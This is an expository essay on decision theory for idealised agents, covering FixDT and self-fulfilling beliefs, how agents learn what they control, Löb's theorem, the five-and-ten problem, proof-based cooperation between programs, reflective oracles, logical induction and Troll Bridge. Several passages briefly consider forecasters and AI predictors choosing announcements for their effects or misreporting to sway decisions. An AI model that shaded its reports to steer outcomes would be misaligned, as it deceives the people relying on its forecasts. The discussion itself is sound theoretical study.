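Scott Garrabrant proposed the idea of choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs and called it FixDT. Alex Mennen (2018), in *When wishful thinking works*, explained it with the example of a patient who knows her pill is a placebo that will cure her if and only if she believes it will. She will be right whether she expects to recover or to stay ill, so she may as well expect to recover. Abram Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, developed the idea and asked whether an agent could learn what it needs to know to apply it.

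### Two constraints

The patient would have nothing to choose if she already had a settled credence. If she were sure she would stay ill, she would be right, and the evidence would never give her a reason to change her mind. Demski therefore gives the agent a *belief function* b instead of a starting credence. For any probability distribution p, b(p) is the distribution that would hold if the agent believed p. The agent must then satisfy two constraints:

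- The *epistemic constraint* is that b(p) = p, so the belief must be self-consistent.
- The *instrumental constraint* is that, among the distributions with b(p) = p, the agent adopts one with the highest expected utility, calculated with p itself.

If the agent thinks its beliefs have no influence on the world, b gives the same distribution q for every p. Then q is the only fixed point, and the agent believes q, as in ordinary decision theory. The instrumental constraint matters only when there are several fixed points. For example, the newspaper that could correctly forecast a bank run at 10%, 60% or 90% would publish 10% if it wanted the bank to survive.

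It is less clear that a forecaster should use this freedom on someone else's behalf. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. An oracle that picks one of them is choosing the startup's chance of success on grounds that aren't in the question. The paper proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. It requires the set to be a fixed point of a function on sets, and uses the smallest such set. Requiring only that the true probability fall inside the set once it is announced would be too weak, because the whole interval from 0 to 1 always passes that test.

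FixDT does not specify how the agent finds the fixed points. Skyrms's deliberator adjusts step by step and may end at different resting points depending on where it starts, whereas an agent that follows FixDT has to compare all the fixed points. Demski notes that the conditions that guarantee repeated adjustment converges often leave only one fixed point, in which case the agent has no alternatives to compare.

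### Why the belief function is continuous

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the agent can satisfy the epistemic constraint. If b is discontinuous, the agent may be unable to. Demski gives the example of a sentence X that reads "the agent's credence in X is below ½". The accurate belief function jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, so no credence is self-consistent. The same problem arises with the promotion that Alice's boss would grant only if she thought it unlikely.

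Demski defends continuity by pointing out that b represents how the agent forms beliefs, which need not match the facts exactly. He suggests thinking of continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. Suppose b falls linearly from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, so its fixed point is ½. But X is false at a credence of exactly ½, so the agent satisfies the epistemic constraint only because its belief function is wrong at that point.

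Mennen handles this case better by filling in the jump, so that at ½ the function returns the whole interval from 0 to 1, and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point there. He also supposes that the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately. If its actual credence is ½ plus a tiny error, equally likely to be positive or negative, X is true half the time, so ½ is the right credence for an agent that cannot detect the error.

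### Mixing hypotheses

An agent is usually unsure how the world responds to its beliefs. It can then average several belief functions, each with a weight:

b(p) = w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p), where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

If b₁ and b₂ are constant, mixing them is the usual averaging of two probability distributions. Belief functions can also represent partial information, which a mixture can combine. In Demski's example, b₁ changes the probability of an event X₁ to 1/5 and leaves everything else as close as possible to what it was, while b₂ rules out every case in which only one of X₁ and a second event X₂ occurs. The belief that both events have probability 1/5 and always occur together is a fixed point of every mixture of b₁ and b₂.

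Demski says that this is the only fixed point, but there are exceptions, because ruling out cases can't restore a possibility that already has probability 0. If the agent is sure that X₂ is false, an even mixture also has a fixed point where X₁ has probability 0.1, which violates both pieces of information. The agent might adopt this fixed point if it had the highest expected utility.

### Acts that follow beliefs

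So far the agent chooses only what to believe. An ordinary agent would then need a second step to choose an act based on those beliefs. Demski removes this step by making acts follow directly from beliefs. Suppose a robot's motor turns on with exactly the probability the robot assigns to this. Every credence about the motor is then self-consistent, and by choosing the best one the robot also chooses whether to run the motor. Mennen points out that this recovers the usual rule of taking the act with the highest expected utility.

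The agent no longer needs a list of possible acts, because its acts are whatever parts of the world respond to its beliefs. On this view, when Demski types a word, his fingers respond to what he expects them to type, much as troops go where their general expects them to. He hopes to treat observations similarly, as belief functions whose output depends on the world.

A short post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, reaches a similar view from an example about self-confidence. Someone who thinks she is competent tries to improve and becomes more competent, while someone who thinks she is incompetent does not try, so each turns out to be right. The post concludes that people should choose the most productive of such beliefs. It also claims that someone who could predict herself well enough would not suffer from *akrasia* (acting against one's own judgement). A commenter replies that a person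 can correctly predict she will stay in bed and still wish she would get up. The commenter seems right, because believing that one will get up is self-consistent only if one then gets up, and some people on some mornings would stay in bed despite the belief.

### Newcomb's problem again

FixDT gives no verdict on Newcomb's problem until we specify how the belief function b treats the opaque box. Let a be the agent's credence that it will take only that box, and suppose the agent acts on this credence, as the robot's motor does. The table compares two such functions.

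| Probability of a full box if the agent believes a | Expected value of a self-consistent belief | Best belief |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 + 999,000a | a = 1, one box |
| q, whatever a is | 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − a) | a = 0, both boxes |

The dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers becomes a dispute about b, since a one-boxer will use the first function and a two-boxer the second. Demski allows either reading. He calls b "a (causal?) story about what actually happens". He later says that the true belief function can be understood through frequencies, as what happens over many trials when an agent has a given belief, and that causal decision theorists may prefer to understand it as the causal effect of the belief. If the predictor is reliable, the frequency reading gives a function like the first, and the causal reading gives the second.

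The causal reading also weakens the epistemic constraint. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and a two-boxer uses q = ½. Her belief is a fixed point of her own b, even though people who are sure they will take both boxes find a full box only 10% of the time. She can correct this by requiring q to be the right credence for someone with her expectations about her own choice, while still holding q fixed when she compares the acts. This amounts to requiring that her choice be ratifiable, and only two-boxing is.

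The twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma face the same choice. If an agent thinks her twin's chance of cooperating varies with her own credence that she will cooperate, she can choose the fixed point where both cooperate. Demski considers this little better than what EDT offers, and knows of no account of how two agents would learn to cooperate this way.

Mennen suggests that FixDT may also explain how players reach good Nash equilibria. He says that if the first player always makes a best reply and the second, knowing this, picks the best fixed point, the result is the Nash equilibrium that is best for the second player. Newcomb's problem is a counterexample if the first player is a predictor who wants to be right. The only Nash equilibrium is two-boxing with an empty box, but being sure of one-boxing is a fixed point for an agent that acts on its credences, and it yields $1,000,000. Mennen's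 claim would hold if the agent's act also had to be a best reply, but his own way of making acts follow beliefs does not require this.

### Why not choose a false belief that works better?

A credence that isn't a fixed point can have better consequences than any fixed point. The nervous speaker's chance of stumbling is 0.2 + 0.5x when her credence that she will stumble is x. The only fixed point is 0.4, but if she were sure she wouldn't stumble, the chance would be 0.2. If she cares about her speech, it is unclear why she should choose 0.4.

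Mennen answers that the speaker can't choose a credence of 0 for the sake of its effect. Let f(μ) be the distribution that results from believing μ. An agent that chooses μ because of how good f(μ) would be is already acting as if it believed f(μ). The world then responds to f(μ), and the result is f(f(μ)). If the speaker chooses to believe 0 because this would bring the chance down to 0.2, her real expectation is 0.2, so the chance is 0.3. If she notices this, she expects 0.3 and the chance is 0.35, and so on toward 0.4.

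The argument assumes that the world responds to the expectation the agent bases her choice on. This is plausible if her nerves respond to what she really expects. But a newspaper's editors can expect one thing and print another, and readers respond to what is printed. That is how a forecaster could improve her score by announcing that an event was impossible without believing it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines AI systems that optimise a prediction without optimising its effects on the world, and argues that this leads to fixed points. For announced forecasts, then, a fixed point has to come from how the forecaster is trained or rewarded.

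The argument also assumes that the speaker makes her calculation and holds the resulting belief at the same time. If she could take a pill tonight that would make her sure of success tomorrow, her credence that she will stumble could be 0.2 when she takes the pill and 0 when she speaks. This plan is coherent and only requires her to forget or ignore her reasons.

Mennen's argument shows that a transparent agent can't knowingly keep a belief that isn't a fixed point. This justifies the epistemic constraint for such an agent, and it explains why FixDT would not let Emily deny that there is a child in front of her, however much she might gain. The argument does not show that an agent who keeps correcting itself will reach a fixed point. If the true chance is always 1 − x when the agent's credence is x, an agent that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.1, back to 0.9, and so on for ever.

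### Why the agent may never learn what it controls

Telling a robot how its motor responds to its beliefs is hardly an improvement on giving it a list of acts. Demski therefore wants the robot to learn the true belief function, or at least its fixed points, from experience. This is difficult because the robot observes only whether the motor turns on, not the probability that the motor would have turned on if the robot had believed something else.

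Suppose the motor makes three random draws, each of which comes up "on" with probability p, the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. The motor then follows the majority. The true belief function is

t(p) = 3p² − 2p³,

with fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. A credence of 0.6 makes the true probability 0.648, so a robot that corrects its credence to match what it observes moves to 0.648, then 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899. From 0.4 it would move down towards 0. The points 0 and 1 are *attracting*, because nearby credences move closer to them, and ½ is *repelling*, because nearby credences move away. The slope of t, which is 6p(1 − p), gives the same answer. A fixed point attracts if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels if it is above 1 or below −1. Here it is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle.

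The same function appears in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, which describes an urn from which someone repeatedly draws three balls and then adds one of the majority colour. The probability that the share of red balls settles at ½ is zero. Demski likewise thinks an agent may be able to learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones.

He imagines the hypotheses as traders in a market, an image from Garrabrant's work on logical induction. A hypothesis that pulls the credence down gains weight if the event doesn't happen and loses weight if it does. Near an attracting point, the hypotheses that push the credence toward that point tend to gain weight. At a credence of 0.9, for example, the motor turns on 97% of the time, so hypotheses that push the credence up tend to gain weight.

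But an agent can fail to learn even an attracting fixed point. Suppose the robot wants the motor on, so that 1 is the best fixed point, and gives half its weight to t and half to a false hypothesis, g(p) = p/2, which moves every credence halfway to 0.

| Robot's credence p | True probability t(p) | Even mixture of t and g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.276 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
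| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.474 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 |

The mixture is below p everywhere except at 0. Setting ½t(p) + ½g(p) equal to p and dividing by p gives 4p² − 6p + 3 = 0, which has no real solution, so 0 is the only self-consistent belief. The robot adopts it, and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights stay the same, and the robot will never find out that it could have turned the motor on.

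This failure depends on the weights. If t has weight w, the mixture has other fixed points only when w is at least 0.8. At w = 0.9, the best fixed point is a credence of 0.94. The true probability is then 0.99, while g gives 0.47, so the evidence strongly favours t and the robot soon learns to run its motor reliably. A false hypothesis of this kind does permanent harm only if it starts with more than a fifth of the weight. But a robot with many hypotheses can't assume it will give the true one a weight of 0.8 before it has any evidence.

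Demski compares the problem to a "futarchy hack", in which a trader bets so much money that a policy will turn out badly that nobody adopts it. Since nobody tests the bet, the trader gets the money back. The forecaster who lied about an action to talk a decision maker out of it used the same trick. Demski thinks decision markets, proposed by Caspar Oesterheld, are perhaps the best remedy for untested bets, but he has no specific proposal for combining them with FixDT.

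### Borrowing from active inference

FixDT resembles *active inference*, a theory in which an agent moves by predicting its own movements. But active inference also biases the agent's predictions towards success, and Demski considers whether adding this bias to FixDT would solve the learning problem.

One version puts the bias in the motor. He calls a motor a "friendly actuator" if its design makes it easy for the agent to learn to use. A motor that turns on with probability equal to the robot's credence p isn't friendly, because every credence is then a fixed point and none attracts. If the motor instead turns on with probability 0.2 + 0.8p, the only fixed point is 1, and it attracts. This also solves the earlier problem, because the robot can now learn that g is wrong. If it gives equal weight to the true function and to g, the mixture is 0.1 + 0.65p, whose only fixed point is about 0.29.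 At that credence the motor turns on 43% of the time, rather than the 14% given by g.

Demski is dissatisfied with this remedy because the motor must contain some information about what counts as success. A greater bias lets the robot learn to bring about more good outcomes, but it also means the motor makes more of the decision. One might as well have the motor take the best act given the robot's beliefs, which is classical decision theory.

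The other version biases the beliefs. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts influence bank runs. About 5% more runs happen than the network forecasts, whatever number it gives, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives tell them to report 10% less than they expect. If the network applies both adjustments each week, the number of runs falls by 5.5% a week (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). But once viewers notice, they can undo the 10% cut, and the number grows by 5% a week again. Demski also asks why anyone should call the reported figures probabilities if they are no longer meant to be accurate.

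*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) objects both to FixDT and to this remedy. Under FixDT, an agent has to find every equilibrium of its whole system of beliefs before it can take any act. Active inference avoids the search by fixing the agent's credence in its goal at an artificially high level, but this can lead to the wrong act. In the post's example, a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She is 25% confident that she will train, so her credence in winning is

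0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

If she raises her credence in winning to 0.28, her beliefs are consistent only if her credence in training rises to 0.75. That helps, but if all she wants is to win, she should train for certain. If she raised her credence in winning above 0.36, no amount of training would make her beliefs consistent, so she would have to adopt false beliefs about how much training helps.

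The post suggests replacing fixed goals with "drives", which pull credences upwards. Evidence does not counter this pull on the runner's credence that she will train, because that credence is self-fulfilling, so even a weak drive can raise it to nearly 1. Evidence still constrains the agent's other beliefs, which would stay accurate in the limit of very weak drives.

This works for the runner because nothing pushes her credence in training back down. But if a drive adds 0.05 to t(p) for the robot with the three draws, the robot can still settle at a credence of about 0.06, with its motor nearly always off. This low fixed point disappears only when the drive adds almost 0.1, by which point the drive is no longer weak. The post acknowledges that its agents may get stuck in a poor equilibrium, whereas an agent that follows FixDT can jump to the best one it recognises.

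### Replies to the learning problem

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *FixDT*, saw nothing wrong with giving up the repelling fixed points, and sketched how learning could work over time. An agent watches two switches, A and B, each with two positions. It believes that it controls one of them and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If it controls a switch and gives a position credence x, the switch takes that position with probability

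f(x) = ½ + ½∛(2x − 1).

This function has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at ½. Suppose the agent starts with equal weight on both hypotheses and wants A to be up. Its credence that A will be up must satisfy x = ½f(x) + ½ × ½, and the best solution is x = 0.68. A will then be up 85% of the time if the agent controls it, but only half the time if it is a fair coin. The agent can therefore discover which hypothesis is true. If it does control A, its best credence approaches 1 as its weight on that hypothesis approaches 1.

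Kosoy contrasts this with f(x) = ½ + ½(2x − 1)³, which makes ½ attracting and 0 and 1 repelling. With this function, while the agent is unsure which switch it controls, its only self-consistent credence is ½, so it has nothing to choose.

Her sketch shows that an agent can learn what it controls in at least one case, but it doesn't answer Demski's example of the false hypothesis. The hypothesis that A is a fair coin weakens the good fixed point without removing it, and its prediction there differs from the truth. The robot's false hypothesis removes the good fixed point, and its prediction at the only remaining fixed point matches the truth.

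Demski worries that the attracting fixed points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful. A commenter on his post thought repelling points should not be hard to find. If credences just below some region move down and those just above it move up, as they do at 0.4 and 0.6 in the robot's case, continuity implies a fixed point in between. Demski replied that a trader who holds the market at such a point makes no reliable profit by doing so and will eventually go broke.

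The same commenter denied that the learning problem is special. In the commenter's example, doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes might create utopia, but nobody will ever find out because nobody thinks it worth trying. People don't usually consider this a defect in decision theory. Demski partly accepts the comparison. He thinks these difficulties may be "just the way it is", and that they count against FixDT only in the sense that it would be better without them.

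But he points out a difference in how the agents can explore. An agent that follows FixDT can try only beliefs it already considers self-consistent, so its experiments can't confirm a fixed point it didn't already believe in. The commenter answered that the agent could still learn indirectly, because what it observes at one fixed point can change its beliefs about others. The commenter added that once the agent tried a new fixed point, hypotheses that had ruled it out would lose weight.

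Very little exploration would be enough for the robot. If it could be sure that the motor would turn on, the motor would turn on. Each such trial would double the weight of t relative to g, because t gives that outcome a probability of 1 and g gives it ½. After two trials, t has a weight of 0.8, and a second fixed point appears at ¾. After three, its weight is 8/9 and the best fixed point is 0.93. But the robot cannot make even the first trial, because its mixture of t and g gives the motor only a 0.75 probability of turning on if the robot is sure that it will. The robot would have to adopt a belief that it considers false, whereas someone can try the handstand without expecting it to work.

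## Agents that can prove facts about their own choice

A false hypothesis kept the robot from learning to use its motor. An agent that knew its own program and surroundings completely, and always reasoned correctly, would have no false hypotheses, but it could still reject a good act because of a belief it never tests. Such an agent may be able to prove which act it will take, and any statement then follows logically from the assumption that it takes a different one.

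*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will take only one of its available acts, but to choose well it has to evaluate the others too. EDT can't evaluate an act that has probability 0, because probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't help much. In the paper's example, an agent takes the best act only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking that act, the agent is damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best act looks bad.

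### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that pays out whatever A takes. A has the source code of both programs and searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express claims about programs and proofs, because numbers can encode both.

In the version in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. If a long search turns up no such proof, it takes $10. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent then goes wrong as follows:

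1. Suppose PA proves P, and the proof is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds a proof in which x is 5 and y is 0, so it takes $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of P is true too. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can establish this by examining the two programs.
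6. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Because it takes $5, any statement that begins "if it takes $10" is true in the logician's sense, whether it ends with the agent getting nothing or getting a million. The agent's mistake is to use such a statement to judge what taking $10 is worth. The result also depends on how the program is written. If the agent had looked for proofs that $10 was better, and taken $5 by default, the same reasoning would have led it to take $10.

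Preferring short proofs does not solve the problem. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world program that does a long calculation before it pays the larger sum. A straightforward proof that the larger sum is available must include the calculation, but the misleading proof can omit it and stay short. Uncertainty may not help either, since according to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can reason the same way within that 95%.

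### Löb's theorem

Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical sentence stating that a proof of φ exists in PA. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is that

if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of some sentence would imply the sentence, then PA can prove the sentence. Anyone who trusts PA believes □φ → φ for every φ, but by the theorem, PA can prove this only when it can prove φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that if φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

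The proof uses three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists:

- If PA proves a sentence A, it also proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA proves □A → □□A.

Gödel's method of self-reference also supplies a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to □ψ → φ. If PA proves □φ → φ, it can then prove each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the choice of ψ.
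2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the first two facts.
3. □ψ → □φ, because □ψ implies □□ψ by the third fact.
4. □ψ → φ, because □φ → φ.
5. ψ, because it is equivalent to line 4.
6. □ψ, by the first fact.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

### Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

The same theorem can help two agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each can read the other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't be exploited, but it defects against a copy that differs only in formatting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

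When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates and B the sentence that the second does. PA can see from the code that □B → A and □A → B. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half, so PA also proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both programs find the proofs they need, and they cooperate.

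FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would do better to defect. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system proves that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The stronger system is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and PA alone cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

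A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It shows that two FairBots that search all proofs of up to k symbols cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists the required size of k as an open problem.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks this cooperation with the proof-verification software Lean. It also shows that the limited FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, defects against a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, while that program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and each proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must act differently, and FairBot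 can't be the one that cooperates because it never cooperates with a defector. By the same symmetry, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of defection will defect against each other if k is large, taking the action they search for a proof of instead of their default action.

Cooperation by proof doesn't refute CDT, although Barasz and colleagues compare the game with Newcomb's problem. The opponent reads the program a player submits, so submitting FairBot causes an opposing FairBot to cooperate, and no other program would earn more against that opponent. A causalist could therefore submit FairBot. Barasz and colleagues deny that their results show rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, because the programs need perfectly reliable access to each other's code and perhaps an impractical amount of computation.

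### Fixed points in logic

When a FairBot meets a copy of itself, the sentence "FairBot cooperates" is true if and only if PA can prove it. The sentence is therefore a fixed point p of the equation p ↔ □p. The table compares this equation with three others.

| What PA must prove about p | Sentences that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| p ↔ p | Every sentence |
| p ↔ not p | None, if PA is consistent |
| p ↔ □p | Only sentences that PA proves |
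| p ↔ not □p | Only sentences equivalent to "PA is consistent" |

In the last two rows, p appears on the right only inside □. The modal fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists in every such case, and a companion theorem guarantees that PA can prove all solutions equivalent. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, these results require neither continuity nor randomisation, and they give a single answer. A sentence can even be equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable, although "p ↔ not p" has no solution, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

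The patient with the placebo had two self-consistent beliefs, and under FixDT she should choose the better one. If the pill instead cured her exactly when PA proved that it would, there would be only one solution, and she would recover. But if the pill failed exactly when PA proved its failure, it would fail. Löb's theorem removes the choice among fixed points whether the outcome is good or bad, but only because whoever wrote the program or designed the pill has in effect already made that choice.

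### Making the act impossible to foresee

The misleading proof worked because the agent could prove that it would not take $10. Vladimir Nesov's remedy, called "playing chicken with the universe", is for the agent to look first for a proof that it will not do some act, and to do that act immediately if it finds one. If PA proves only truths, the agent can never find such a proof, because it would then do the act and make the proven statement false. After this search, the agent evaluates its acts without being misled.

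*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows that a certain class of agents needs a safeguard like Nesov's rule. These agents try out possible payoffs for each act in a known order and keep the first one they can prove. An idealised device tells them whether PA proves any given sentence. If such an agent first tries a payoff of 5 for taking $5 and 0 for taking $10, it takes the $5, as before. It avoids this mistake if it first tries an absurdly high payoff for each act, say $1,000. If it ever proved that it would not do some act, it would also prove that the act pays $1,000 and would then choose it, contradicting the first proof. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, and the paper proves that starting at or above the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best act in every such problem.

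The drawback is that the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen adds that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite itself, and that the rule does not easily extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

One could instead hide the agent's code from its proof search. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that this again treats the agent as separate from the world it reasons about. An agent that cannot examine its own code may also be unable to prove that a twin or a predictor is running the same code, and proving this was the reason for using proofs.

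An agent that evaluates its acts correctly can still lose by proving too much. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human, who knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The agent proves that the human will write 9, so it writes 1.

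### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, is a test for such repairs. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying away. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses exactly if PA is inconsistent, since an agent that relied on PA could then prove anything.

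A simple agent crosses if and only if it can prove that crossing yields 10. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves T and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed because PA proves that crossing yields 10. Combined with T, this means PA also proves that the agent does not cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and PA can verify this by checking the proof the agent found. So PA is inconsistent.
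4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So PA proves □T → T, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.

The agent does not cross the bridge. Demski objects to its certainty that crossing would have blown up the bridge, because this treats the consistency of arithmetic as something the agent controls by choosing whether to cross. He does not object to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent.

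The problem is worse for an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose it maximises expected utility conditional on its act, except that it crosses at once if its credence in crossing is 0, which is a probabilistic form of Nesov's rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. If PA proved T, the agent would be certain that crossing was bad and could cross only because of the exception, so T would be true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T, and the agent refuses to cross. An agent that gave its logic a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty should value crossing at 9.99998, but this agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

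Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. The agent avoids an act because the act would be a symptom of a problem, although abstaining would not fix the problem. One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane, since if the agent crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. A player who starts by deciding that only a lunatic would play the move may avoid a good move for no reason except that he avoids it.

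The troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing rather than to the crossing itself, so Yudkowsky and Soares could call the problem unfair. That objection excuses the agent's failure to collect 10, but not its belief about what would happen if it crossed.

### Reflective oracles

Nesov's rule stops an agent from predicting itself. A *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, permits self-prediction but sometimes gives random answers. It is an imaginary device that programs can query about any program, including programs that query the oracle. If the query is whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomise its answer in any proportion.

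A program can be written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to randomise.

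The proof that such oracles exist describes an oracle as a list of probabilities of answering yes, one for each possible question. Each list has a corresponding set of lists that would correctly answer questions about programs that use the original list. A reflective oracle is a list that belongs to its own set. Since the list is infinitely long, the proof needs an extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

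With an oracle, the agent in the five-and-ten problem can ask what the world would pay if "5" or "10" replaced its act, without supposing that its own program outputs something else. But it then holds everybody else's behaviour fixed, as a causalist does, so two such agents play a Nash equilibrium and defect in the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma. The oracle's answers may also not be unique. If a program asks the same question as the contrary program but obeys the answer, an oracle can answer yes, answer no or toss a fair coin, and all three would be correct. Provability would determine the answer, as it does for FairBot. No computer could run a reflective oracle, although theorists use them to model learning agents in worlds that contain other such agents.

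### Logical induction

An ordinary agent cannot instantly see everything that follows from what it knows, so it could have intermediate degrees of belief, or credences, about its act before it proves anything. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a method for assigning such credences. It treats each arithmetical sentence as a stock whose price on a given day is the agent's credence in it, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. The defining condition, as Levine states it, is that no trader who calculates in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

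The traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices each day at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. This also lets the market handle self-reference. If the sentence for each day is "today's price of this sentence is below ½", its price approaches ½ over time.

Such an agent can choose by comparing its expected utility conditional on each act. But if its credence that it will take the $10 falls towards 0, bets on what taking it would yield almost never get tested, as in the futarchy hack, so nothing corrects a price that is far too low. The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an act at random.

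*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how exploration can lose an agent money in a form of Newcomb's problem. The predictor has the same credences as the agent and pays a bonus if it expects the agent to take $5 rather than $10. Suppose the bonus is $100 times its credence that the agent will take $5. An agent that always took $5 would receive nearly $105, and one that always took $10 would receive little more than $10. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same whichever act the agent tries when exploring, and taking $10 always yields $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take $10 and loses nearly all of the bonus. By exploring, it learns the causal effect of each act, which is all a causalist wants to know, but not how much it would gain from being predicted to take $5.

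The post's other obstacle arises in counterfactual mugging when Omega uses the result of a calculation instead of a coin. An agent that wants to judge its policy as it would have before it knew the result has to decide which of its earlier credences to use.

Exploration doesn't help on the troll's bridge either, since the troll counts randomness as a bad reason to cross. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof that crossing is fatal and stops.

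### Whether there is a fact about the act not taken

Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, which would specify what would be true if a deterministic program returned something it does not return. FDT needs such a theory too. In one of their examples, the outputs "low", "medium" and "high" are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a program always returns "low". A search for proofs may recommend "medium", because PA proves that the program does not return "medium" and so proves, vacuously, that returning it would yield 3. "High" seems obviously the best choice, but they are not sure that it is meaningful to ask what would have happened if the program had returned something else. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent that could have chosen otherwise.

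If there are such facts, some rule should identify them. Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that the real consequences of an act are those that have short proofs when no comparably short proof rules the act out. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a counterexample that became the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 from one act. The other act gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and the agent takes it only if it can prove that it gives 10. The conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 from the second act, although PA is presumably consistent, in which case the act would have given 10.

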